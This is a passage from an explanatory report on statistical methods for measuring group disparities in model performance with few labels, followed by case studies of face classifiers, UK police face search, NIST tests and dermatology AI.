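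If the reference set also has trusted answers, the evaluator can compare its error rate with the weighted error rate. In the example, the difference between 7.6% and 2% would reveal the missing night pictures. A bias of 1 percentage point would be too small to detect with 400 people.

### Estimating the missing answers from the model's scores

Many models give a score between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the answer is yes. A model is calibrated if these probabilities are right, so that 90% of the cases with a score of 0.9 really are positive. An evaluator could then work out the model's accuracy without any labels, but few models are calibrated that well, and their scores may be less reliable for some groups than for others. Ji and colleagues therefore use a few labelled cases to correct the scores in each group:

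1. Run the model on all the cases, labelled and unlabelled, and record the scores.
2. For each group, fit a curve to the labelled cases that converts a score into a more accurate probability.
3. Use the curve to estimate, for every unlabelled case, the probability that the model's answer is right.
4. Average these probabilities with the labelled results in each group, and subtract one group's average from the other's.

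The curve that converts a score *s* into a probability *f*(*s*) has three adjustable numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*:

$$\log\frac{f(s)}{1-f(s)} = c + a\log s - b\log(1-s)$$

If *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, the scores do not change. For a group with few labelled cases, the method estimates the curve partly from the other groups' curves. Ji and colleagues repeat the calculation for 800 plausible sets of curves, which gives a range for the gap as well as an estimate.

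Suppose the model answers yes for 1,000 unlabelled people from group B, with a score of 0.9 for 600 of them and 0.7 for the other 400. Taken at face value, these scores imply that 82% of the answers are right. If the labelled cases show that group B's answers are right 80% of the time when scored 0.9 and 60% of the time when scored 0.7, the estimate falls to 72%.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on data for which they already had all the correct answers. The table shows how far, on average, the estimated accuracy gap was from the true gap in the Adult census data. The race results are for a small neural network and the gender results are for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

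| Labelled cases | Race gap, labels alone | Race gap, with unlabelled cases | Gender gap, labels alone | Gender gap, with unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5 points | 3.9 points | 17.7 points | 4.8 points |
| 100 | 8.2 points | 3.5 points | 5.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

The method helps most when the labels alone are almost useless. With 1,000 labels, it helped only slightly for race and did worse than labels alone for gender. It also improves estimates of gaps in true positive rates. With 200 labels from the Adult data, the average error for the gap between men and women was 15 to 16 points using labels alone. Adding unlabelled cases reduced it to between 4 and 12 points, depending on the model.

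Ten labelled people from the Adult data would include only one or two who are not white. The method must then rely mostly on the model's own scores and on its starting assumption that those scores are roughly right in every group. That assumption is risky in an audit, which checks whether the model fails one group without any sign of it in the scores.

#### Intervals that are too narrow

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the unlabelled cases can add a persistent bias if the true relationship between scores and answers does not follow their curve. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, simulated such a failure with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled cases. The method substantially underestimated the gap in true positive rates, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labelled cases, that figure fell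 below 40%, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals without removing the bias, as a larger sample does in a biased survey.

Gao and Gronsbell's own method, Infairness, also predicts the missing answers from the scores, but adds other facts about each person and uses more flexible curves. Its main safeguard is to include the model's yes-or-no decision as a predictor in the curve. The fitted curve then predicts the right number of positives both among the labelled people the model flagged and among those it did not. The curve may be wrong for individuals, but its mistakes cancel out in the totals used to calculate a true positive rate.

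They applied Infairness to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge notes, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. It reduced the variance of the measured gaps between white and non-white patients by at least 43.5%, making the estimates about as precise as 1,540 labels alone would have. The gain is much smaller than in Ji and colleagues' tests with ten labels, but it does not depend on the curve having the right shape. The method requires the labelled patients to be a random sample, either overall or within each group. If doctors had labelled the patients they found most interesting, the evaluator would first have to correct for that choice.

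#### Using several models at once

Hospitals and companies can often choose between several models for the same task. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, use all of their scores together in a method called SSME (Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation). Patients who will become critically ill tend to get high scores from all the models, and other patients tend to get low ones. On a graph with one axis per model, the two kinds of patient form overlapping clouds of points. SSME has two steps:

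1. Fit a statistical model of the clouds to all the patients, with the labelled ones showing which cloud is which.
2. Estimate each unlabelled patient's probability of belonging to each cloud, draw possible answers at random with those probabilities, and calculate the models' performance. Repeat this and average the results.

They tested SSME on hospital records with 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled patients, averaging the errors over four performance measures. Compared with using the labels alone, SSME reduced the error in each group's estimated performance by a factor of 5.3 when groups were defined by sex, 2.6 by race and 2.4 by age. Ji and colleagues' method reduced it by factors of 3.0, 2.4 and 2.2 on the same data, so the advantage of using several models was large only for sex.

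Twenty labels are a weak baseline, because splitting them by race or age leaves only a handful in some groups. SSME's advantage over labels alone for overall accuracy, averaged across five tasks, fell from a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels to 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100.

SSME also assumes more about the groups than Ji and colleagues' method. It fits one set of clouds for everyone, so patients with the same scores get the same estimated risk regardless of group. If a score of 0.7 means a higher risk for Black patients than for white patients, SSME will tend to hide the difference. Similarly, if the models all give low scores to the same seriously ill patients, SSME will put those patients in the healthy cloud and count the models' mistakes as correct answers.

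### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses predictions without assuming they are accurate. It first calculates an estimate as if the predictions were true, then uses the labelled cases to measure the estimate's error and correct it.

To measure an error rate in this way, the evaluator needs a checker, a program that predicts whether the model has made a mistake. A slower and more accurate model could serve as the checker by flagging every case in which it disagrees with the model under test. Let *G* be 1 if the model really was wrong and *f* be 1 if the checker flags the case. With *N* unlabelled cases and *n* labelled ones, the estimate is

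$$\hat e_{PP} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j}_{\text{mean prediction, unlabelled}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i-f_i)}_{\text{mean correction, labelled}}$$

The two parts come from separate cases, so their variances add up:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{G-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Suppose a company has 20,000 unlabelled door-camera pictures of different people from group B and labels another 200 chosen at random. The model was wrong on 20 of the 200. The checker flagged 24, of which 16 were real mistakes and 8 were false alarms, and missed the other 4 mistakes. The mean correction is (20 − 24)/200, or −2%. If the checker flags 13% of the unlabelled pictures, the estimated error rate is 13% − 2% = 11%.

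*G* − *f* is 1 for the 4 missed mistakes, −1 for the 8 false alarms and 0 for everyone else, so its variance is about 0.06. The standard error is √(0.06/200 + 0.113/20,000), or 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 200 labels alone. The 95% interval runs from 7.6% to 14.4%, and the estimate is about as precise as one from 300 labels alone. To measure a gap between two groups, the company would make the same calculation for each group and subtract one estimate from the other.

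#### Why bad predictions do no lasting harm

If both sets of pictures come from the same population, the checker flags the same share of each on average. The formula adds this share once and subtracts it once, so it cancels out and leaves the true error rate. This holds for any checker that wasn't trained on the labelled cases, since its accuracy on those would overstate its accuracy on other pictures.

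A bad checker only makes the estimate less precise. The next table assumes a model with a 10% error rate, 200 labelled cases and 20,000 unlabelled ones. Each of the first three checkers produces as many false alarms as missed mistakes.

| Checker | Standard error | What the 200 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 2% of cases | 1.0 points | 860 labels |
| Wrong on 6% of cases | 1.7 points | 300 labels |
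| Wrong on 10% of cases | 2.2 points | 180 labels |
| Tosses a coin | 4.1 points | 50 labels |

A checker helps only if it is wrong less often than the model under test, and this condition is harder to meet as models improve. An evaluator can reduce the error a poor checker adds by multiplying every *f* in the formula by the same number between 0 and 1. The predictions still cancel out, and the evaluator can set the multiplier close to zero if the checker is useless. In the door example, the best multiplier is about 0.64, which lowers the standard error to 1.5 points, as if there were nearly 400 labels. When there are few labelled cases, using the same ones to choose the multiplier adds a slight bias.

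In Angelopoulos and colleagues' own tests, estimating how many galaxies have spiral arms took 189 labelled images instead of 449, and a question about protein structure took 316 labels instead of 799. In a study of health insurance, where predictions were less informative, the number of labels needed fell by only 16%. In every application, treating the predictions as true gave an interval that did not contain the right answer. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) tested the method separately and confirmed that its intervals and false alarm rates were sound, but found that an earlier way of correcting for predictions was reliable only under very strong assumptions.

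#### Why both sets must come from the same population

The cancellation fails if the unlabelled pictures come from a different source than the labelled ones. Suppose the company used 20,000 press photographs, which are sharp and well lit, and the checker flagged only 4% of them. The estimate would be 4% − 2% = 2%, although the model is wrong on about 10% of the people at the door. The interval would exclude the true rate, and adding a million more press photographs would not correct the error.

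Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to two kinds of difference between the sets. If the mix of inputs differs but a given input leads to the same answers in both sets, the evaluator can weight the labelled cases to match the unlabelled ones. The weights must be known, and the labelled cases must cover every kind of input in the unlabelled set. If only the mix of answers differs, the evaluator can use the labelled cases to estimate how often the predictor confuses one answer with another, then work backwards to the true mix. Angelopoulos and colleagues used this second approach to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013. But both extensions estimate a quantity for the population that the unlabelled set represents, so they are of little use to a company whose unlabelled pictures come from the web but whose system will be used on people standing in front of a door.

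The system's own records are therefore often the best large set for this purpose. They contain the right lighting, cameras and people, except for anyone who has stopped using the system. But as with the other methods for unlabelled cases, the evaluator needs to know the group of every person in the unlabelled set. Asking 20,000 people for their ancestry or skin tone may cost more than labelling a few hundred extra pictures, and using software to guess their groups would make the measured gap between groups less accurate.

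### Choosing which cases to label

The company can get a more precise estimate from 200 labels by using the checker to choose which pictures to label. In the door example, two-thirds of the flagged pictures were real mistakes, compared with about 2% of the others. Whether a flagged picture is a mistake is therefore much harder to predict, so labelling one removes more uncertainty. Neyman allocation assigns about 64 of the 200 labels to flagged pictures, whereas a random sample would include only about 26. This lowers the standard error to 1.4 points, about what 500 random labels would give.

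The evaluator then has to weight the results back to the true proportions, 13% flagged and 87% not. Without weights, the error rate estimated from the 200 labels would be about 23%. Labelling only the flagged pictures would miss every error that the checker doesn't flag.

#### Choosing queries instead of labels

Much of the research on active auditing, in which the auditor chooses each case based on earlier results, focuses on reducing the cost of running cases through someone else's model rather than the cost of labelling them. It assumes that the auditor already has the labels.

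Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, estimate the gap between two groups in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They train two imitations of the model that agree with all its answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and one with the smallest. The auditor queries the model on the cases where the imitations disagree most, and stops when the imitations' gaps are close enough.

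On a set of about 50,000 online comments, this method took 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for stratified random sampling. Estimating it to within 0.05 took 80 queries instead of 452. The model had an unusually large gap of 0.14 because the researchers had deliberately trained it on wrong labels for comments about marginalised groups. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's professions from their biographies. Estimating the gap to within 0.02 took 340 queries instead of 1,748, but the gap itself was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so the error could be as large as the gap.

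*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a way to audit several groups at once. Each query contains one person from each group, and the answer shows only how the model's decisions about them compare. The auditor keeps a list of all the patterns of favouritism that fit the answers so far, and chooses queries for which these patterns imply different answers. The auditor uses the remaining patterns to estimate the largest gap between any two groups' shares of favourable decisions.

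They tested the method with two groups of defendants in the COMPAS data and four groups of applicants in a German credit dataset. After 1,000 queries, it was generally more accurate than estimating the difference directly. Reconstructing the whole model sometimes worked even better, with almost no error when the reconstruction succeeded, but tampering affected it more. When a simulated company altered many of its answers on the COMPAS data to hide a disparity, the reconstruction method's error rose from 0 to 0.074, while the new method's error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

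Ajarra and Basu's measure does not use labels, so it can show that a lender approves fewer people from one group but not that the lender wrongly refuses more of them. An auditor who wants to compare error rates still has to pay for labels.

An auditor can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), auditing the share of favourable decisions in the Adult data this way took about 200 queries on average and gave the right conclusion in every run. Auditing true positive rates took about 2,500 to 2,750 queries and gave the right conclusion in only 20% to 30% of runs, counting inconclusive runs as failures. In another dataset, the true positive rate was easier to audit than the share of favourable decisions for one of the two models. It took about 1,260 queries on average, with the right conclusion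 in 90% of runs, compared with about 2,400 queries and 70% of runs for the share of favourable decisions.

### Synthetic faces and records

If a group has too few real cases, an evaluator could generate synthetic ones. Synthetic faces can be made without recruiting anyone, and in equal numbers for every combination of age, gender and skin tone. Gao and Gronsbell note that in 2023 van Breugel and colleagues proposed adding synthetic cases to small groups. Synthetic records are also useful for testing the audit itself, as in Roy and colleagues' study, because the people who create the records know which disparities they contain.

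A generator has to learn what a group looks like from real examples. When Choi and colleagues trained one on their small reference set alone, it produced no recognisable faces. Adding the large weighted set fixed this and nearly equalised the numbers of men and women. However, the researchers warn that other variation decreases, because the generator learns the under-represented group from fewer pictures. A balanced set can therefore include a group whose members look too much alike.

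Generating synthetic images enlarges a test set without adding more people to it. Suppose a generator learned what darker-skinned women look like only from the 22 in IJB-A, the face test set described earlier, and then produced 10,000 new faces. For an error rate of 10%, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, as if the faces belonged to 10,000 different women. But all the information specific to the group would still come from 22 people. If none of them wore a headscarf, the synthetic faces would be of little use for estimating the error rate on women who do.

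Generated pictures may also be easier or harder for a model than real ones. Choi and colleagues caution that even their gender classifier, which was 98% accurate on real faces, could have blind spots on generated ones. A small reference set of real pictures can reveal a difference in difficulty. If a model errs on 10% of 400 real pictures from group B and 4% of several thousand generated ones, the gap is too large to be chance, and the error rate on generated pictures can't replace the rate on real ones.

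Such a comparison could also matter legally in the EU, where the new permission to process sensitive data to detect bias applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. A company relying on this permission could use the comparison as evidence that it needs real people's data.

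## What purpose-built test sets have found

The best-known balanced test sets contain at most a few hundred people from each group. Some of the disparities they revealed were so large that a few dozen people per group would have been enough to detect them. In two of the cases below, researchers could probably have found the same disparity in existing data.

### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used portraits of members of parliament, which parliaments publish under permissive licences, so they did not have to recruit anyone. To get similar numbers of men and women, they chose countries that ranked high for the share of women in parliament. They started with Rwanda, which ranked first in the world, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden, which were near the top. They then added Senegal and South Africa, the next African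 countries in the ranking.

Three people labelled each portrait, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The gender labels came from names, titles and appearance, so they record how others perceived the members of parliament. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the 1,270 portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

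| Classifier | Darker-skinned women (271) | Darker-skinned men (318) | Lighter-skinned women (296) | Lighter-skinned men (385) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The paper appears to define its error rate incorrectly. It gives the rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which is the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. But the groups' rates average out to the overall rate, which would happen only if each were the share of that group's members the classifier got wrong.

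The 95% confidence interval for the error rate on darker-skinned women is 16% to 26% for Microsoft and 29% to 40% for the other two classifiers. IBM's classifier made one mistake on the 385 lighter-skinned men, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.05% to 1.5%. These intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the gap.

#### A few dozen people would have been enough

By the sample size formula, an 80% chance of detecting the gap between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men requires 30 people per group for Microsoft and 15 for IBM. The formula is unreliable for such small samples. An exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of assuming a normal distribution, requires about 37 people per group for Microsoft and about 20 for IBM.

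Adience, the older test set for gender classifiers, already contained about 160 darker-skinned women. Even the 22 in IJB-A would probably have been enough to detect the gap in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. At the same error rates, Microsoft's classifier would have misclassified four or five of the 22 women and almost none of the 297 lighter-skinned men. Two mistakes among the women would have made the difference statistically significant, and the chance of at least two was 96%.

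Neither set had skin type labels, so Buolamwini and Gebru added them to check how balanced the sets were. They could then have run the classifiers on both sets, but the results would have been harder to interpret because lighting and pose vary widely and the companies might have used such well-known public pictures for training. Twenty-two women would also have given only a rough estimate of the error rate.

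The new set has a similar problem with picture quality. The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, and nearly all the lighter-skinned people were European. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose 437 portraits were the most consistent in lighting and pose. Microsoft's classifier misjudged 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Only 27 of the South African portraits showed lighter-skinned women, but if the classifier had the same error rate for them, it would get all 27 right less than once in a thousand tries. So differences between the countries' photographs cannot fully explain the gap in error rates.

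#### Skin tone may not be the cause

Buolamwini and Gebru measured a gap between groups defined by skin type but doubted that skin tone alone was responsible. They suggested that darker skin might go together with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the classifiers' training data.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar and colleagues (2018) tested whether skin tone explains why gender classifiers are less accurate for some groups. They digitally lightened and darkened only the skin in photographs, and found that this had little effect on the classifiers' answers. Cropping out the hair showed that it did not explain the gap either. Their analysis pointed to differences around the lips, eyes and cheeks, and showed that classifiers relied heavily on makeup to identify a face as female.

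The cause of the errors matters to anyone trying to fix the classifiers, since brightening the pictures would probably not help much. Whatever the cause, darker-skinned women were far more likely to be misclassified, so an evaluator who only wanted to know whom the classifiers failed would not need to settle it.

#### The follow-up audit

In August 2018, after the results had become public, Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' updated classifiers on the same portraits, along with classifiers from Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

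| Classifier | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all improved, while the two companies tested for the first time had gaps about as large as those the first audit found, so public criticism probably contributed to the improvement. But the companies knew which test they had failed and could obtain the portraits. A company that tuned its classifier to these portraits would improve its score more than its performance on other faces.

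The improvement also made the test set less useful. Microsoft's remaining 1.5% error rate amounts to errors on about four women, too few to measure a gap precisely. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 1.5% from one of 0.5% would take about 1,550 people per group, more than the entire set contains. Comparing today's better classifiers would require a larger set even if the portraits had not since been withdrawn.

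### The face search software used by UK police

When UK police have a picture of an unknown suspect, for instance from a security camera, they can search for the face among the roughly 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The software scores how similar the face is to the one in each photo and suggests those that score above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests, police run about 25,000 searches a month, and officers must check every suggestion and look for other evidence before acting on it.

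*Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from the UK's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), reports a test of facial recognition software made by the German company Cognitec. The test used about ten pictures each of 401 people from acting agencies and the Police Cadets, a youth organisation, all of whom had agreed to this use. The pictures included custody-style portraits, smartphone photographs and selfies.

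NPL searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photos, 30,000 of each gender in each of three ethnic groups. The database contained another photo of the person in 3,513 searches and did not in 3,914. In those 3,914 searches, anyone the software suggested was the wrong person, and the false positive identification rate is the share of them in which it suggested someone.

With the threshold at 0.8, the rates differed greatly between groups. NPL published standard errors, which give the following intervals:

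| Group | People | False positive identification rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.8% to 6.2% |
| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 2.6% to 8.4% |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 4.8% to 15.0% |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0% to 1.0% |

The gap between Black and white people is 5.5 percentage points (interval about 2.5 to 8.4), and almost all of it comes from the results for Black women. An evaluator who split the results only by ethnicity would wrongly conclude that the software had the same problem with Black men.

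The ratio between the groups is much less certain than the difference. The rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for white people, but the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself. This happens when only one person in a group has a nonzero rate, so the 0.04% probably comes from a single white woman. A false match for one more white person could have halved the ratio. The interval for white people is also too narrow, because the usual formula is unreliable with so few errors.

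Having ten pictures of each person added less precision than the 3,914 searches might suggest. NPL ran about 1,080 searches with pictures of Black people, assuming they had as many pictures each as everyone else. If those searches had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.7 points, but NPL's figure was 1.5. The design effect, which is the ratio of the two variances, was therefore about 4.7, so the searches gave about as precise an estimate as roughly 230 pictures of different people. With half as many people in each group, the test would have had only about a three-in-four chance of detecting the gap between Black and white people.

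#### What the threshold changes

A lower threshold finds more of the right people but also produces more false matches:

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, white | False positives, Asian | False positives, Black | False positives, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
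| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, so there was no disparity in them. It did miss some groups more often, finding the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people. The evidence for the difference between white and Black people is weak, with a *p*-value of 0.033. A Bonferroni correction for the three ethnic comparisons would require a value below 0.017, though NPL considered such corrections unnecessary.

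NPL analysed false positives at a threshold of 0.8 because the differences were visible there. Choosing a threshold after seeing the results can exaggerate a disparity, but the same groups fared worst at 0.75 and 0.7. When the threshold was lowered from 0.8 to 0.7, the gap between the false positive rates for Black and white people grew from 5.5 to 39 percentage points, while the ratio between them fell from about 140 to 4.4. Someone looking only at the ratio would therefore think that lowering the threshold made the software fairer, although it would expose many more Black people to false matches.

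The Home Office said that the software was more likely to suggest the wrong people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It has not disclosed the threshold that police use, but it said that the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. In NPL's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities are large.

NPL had already tested software from another company, NEC, on people recruited for the same study. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported no significant imbalance in false positives when police scanned crowds with NEC's software at a threshold of 0.6. Scores from different companies' software are not comparable. But only seven people had false matches at that threshold. If about 28% of the participants were Black, as in the Cognitec test, a simple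 statistical test would have detected an imbalance only if at least five of the seven were Black. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were more false matches, and significantly more of them involved Black people. The result at 0.6 shows that false matches were rare, but it is weak evidence that they were equally rare in every group.

#### From the test to the real database

The balanced collection of custody photos suited comparisons between groups, because a face is more likely to be falsely matched when the database contains more people who resemble it. For the same reason, the measured rates do not apply directly to the police's own database.

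NPL estimated how false top suggestions would be divided among groups if the people in the searches had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as people arrested in England and Wales. Black women made up 1% of those arrests and white men 69%. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would receive 9% of the false top suggestions and white men 29%. NPL concluded that the mix of people police search for can affect these shares more than the software's bias does.

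This calculation reweighted the searches but not the database, which still contained equal numbers from each group. If the 19 million real custody photos had the same mix as the arrests, they would include about 190,000 photos of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and 13 million of white men, over 400 times as many. Because most false matches are with someone from the same group as the person in the picture, false positives would become more common for everyone, and the increase could be greatest for white men. The test gives strong evidence that the software confuses some groups' faces more easily than others, but the disparity in real searches could be much smaller or larger than the one it measured.

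The test pictures were also better than many that police use. The faces were in focus and reasonably large, whereas police inspectors later found that officers had submitted blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. NPL notes that police may need to adjust the threshold to suit the picture quality.

#### How the police responded

Police chiefs learned of the bias from NPL's draft findings in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold to a level where the bias was much smaller. This reduced the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that the software was producing too few leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

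These figures do not show how many useful leads the police lost. On NPL's pictures, even raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced the share of people correctly found by only 8 percentage points. If the same was true of real searches, most of the lost suggestions were false matches. But if blurred pictures of the right person often score below 0.9, the police may have lost many correct ones. Finding out would require a test with pictures of the quality police submit.

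Government ministers heard about the findings in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the Home Office did not publish the report until December 2025. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office has bought replacement software and had it tested.

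It also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises press coverage of the inspectorate's November 2026 report, says that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead that required further enquiries, and that in a few cases officers had relied too heavily on a match. The police council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

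#### Why half a million searches did not reveal the disparity

Police ran more than half a million searches of the database between 2018 and 2024. These searches could not reveal the false positive rate, because nobody knew which of the people in the pictures were in the database.

CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that 74% of the 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. Suppose the software finds 99% of the people who are in the database. If 70% of the people searched for are in it, a false positive rate of 16% would produce the observed 74%. If only half are in it, the false positive rate would have to be 49%. The search records can't show which is correct, even if they are split by ethnicity.

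But the custody photos themselves could have revealed it. The 180,000 photos NPL used show about 116,000 people, whose ethnicity, gender and age the police had recorded. A tester could remove all of one person's photos from the database, search for that person, and count any suggestion as a false match. With about 19,000 people in each of the six groups, even an error rate of 0.04% would produce about eight errors in a group, and a rate of 5.5% more than 1,000.

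A test using custody photos would have cost much less than recruiting 401 people and measured the differences far more precisely. But custody photos have even lighting and plain backgrounds, unlike phone pictures, and if someone gave police a different name at a second arrest, the test would count a correct match as a false one. The recruited people are most useful for checking whether the results also apply to ordinary pictures taken in less controlled conditions.

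Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The new set measured this problem more thoroughly, and its publication brought the problem to public attention.

### NIST's tests on millions of photographs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms on large collections of photographs that government agencies already hold. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and arrests.

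False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In the international photographs, they were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false positives than men. Many algorithms developed in China did not have higher rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training data were partly responsible. False negatives, in which an algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person, differed much less between groups.

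These collections are imbalanced, but they have a large advantage over pictures from the web. The agencies photographed people because they had applied for a visa, crossed a border or been arrested, not because a face recognition algorithm worked well on them. Selection may still affect the results, since visa photographs must meet quality standards and police do not arrest people at random. But splitting the results by group gives sound comparisons as long as the agencies' choices do not depend on how well the software performs within each group.

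Size matters most for measuring rare errors. If a system makes one false match in every 100,000 comparisons between different people, an evaluator with one picture each of 100 people can make only 4,950 comparisons and will probably see no errors. The evaluator would need about 450 people from a group to expect one error. Comparing two groups would require dozens of errors, and even more because comparisons that share a face are not independent. NIST can measure such rates even in narrow groups defined by sex, age and country of birth.

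CaraComp cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists that probably comes from NIST's more recent tests. With the best-performing system in March 2025, false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. A set like FHIBE or NPL's could not have measured this ratio. The system may still fail rarely, since even 358 times a tiny error rate may be small. The ratio also compares two extreme groups out of many, and chance can exaggerate such extremes, though much less with millions of photographs than in small sets.

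NIST and NPL both found more false positives for Black people and for women, even though they used different software, photographs and definitions of the groups. Their results for age differed. NIST found more false positives among both the youngest and the oldest people, while in NPL's test, people aged 42 to 76 had a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 2.2% to 5.2% for younger groups. NPL's oldest group covered a wide age range and may have included few elderly people. The custody photos also contained more people in their twenties and thirties than in their sixties, so an older face had fewer chances of a false match with someone of a similar age.

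Large general tests do not always cover the software in use. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, UK police use a version that Cognitec released in 2020, and the company has since updated the software several times, with better results in NIST's tests. A police force relying only on Cognitec's latest NIST results could have underestimated its own version's errors. NPL tested the version the police use, so its small test set was more relevant to them than a much larger test of newer software.

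### Skin disease on darker skin

Medical test sets need reliable diagnoses as well as enough people from each group. For *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) built the Diverse Dermatology Images set from the records of Stanford clinics. It contains 656 pictures of skin conditions from 570 patients, with every diagnosis confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue. Of these pictures, 208 show the two lightest Fitzpatrick skin types, 241 the middle two and 207 the two darkest. To make the lightest and darkest groups comparable, the researchers matched their patients by type of diagnosis, age, gender and the date of the picture.

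They tested three models that distinguish malignant from benign conditions. The table shows how well each model ranks malignant cases above benign ones, measured by AUC (guessing gives 0.5):

| Model | Earlier published AUC | AUC on the new set | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93 to 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

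The drop from the published results is far too large to be chance, since the overall figures have standard errors of only 0.02 to 0.03. For every model, the drop is also larger than the gap between skin types. A developer who looked only at the right-hand columns could miss that the models also performed poorly on light skin.

The gaps between skin types are less certain because only 49 pictures in the lightest group and 48 in the darkest showed malignant conditions. By a standard approximation, the gap of 0.15 for HAM10000 has a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.28, and the intervals for the other two models include zero. With about 200 pictures per group, the set was large enough to show that the models performed much worse than expected, but barely large enough to compare their AUCs by skin type.

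For two of the models, the difference in sensitivity was clearer. DeepDerm detected 69% of the malignant conditions on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest, a gap of 46 percentage points with an interval of about 28 to 64. ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. Sensitivity depends on the score threshold for flagging a condition as malignant, so part of these gaps may come from lower scores on dark skin overall. Lowering the threshold for dark skin could then detect more cancers, with more false alarms, but it could not improve DeepDerm's AUC of 0.50.

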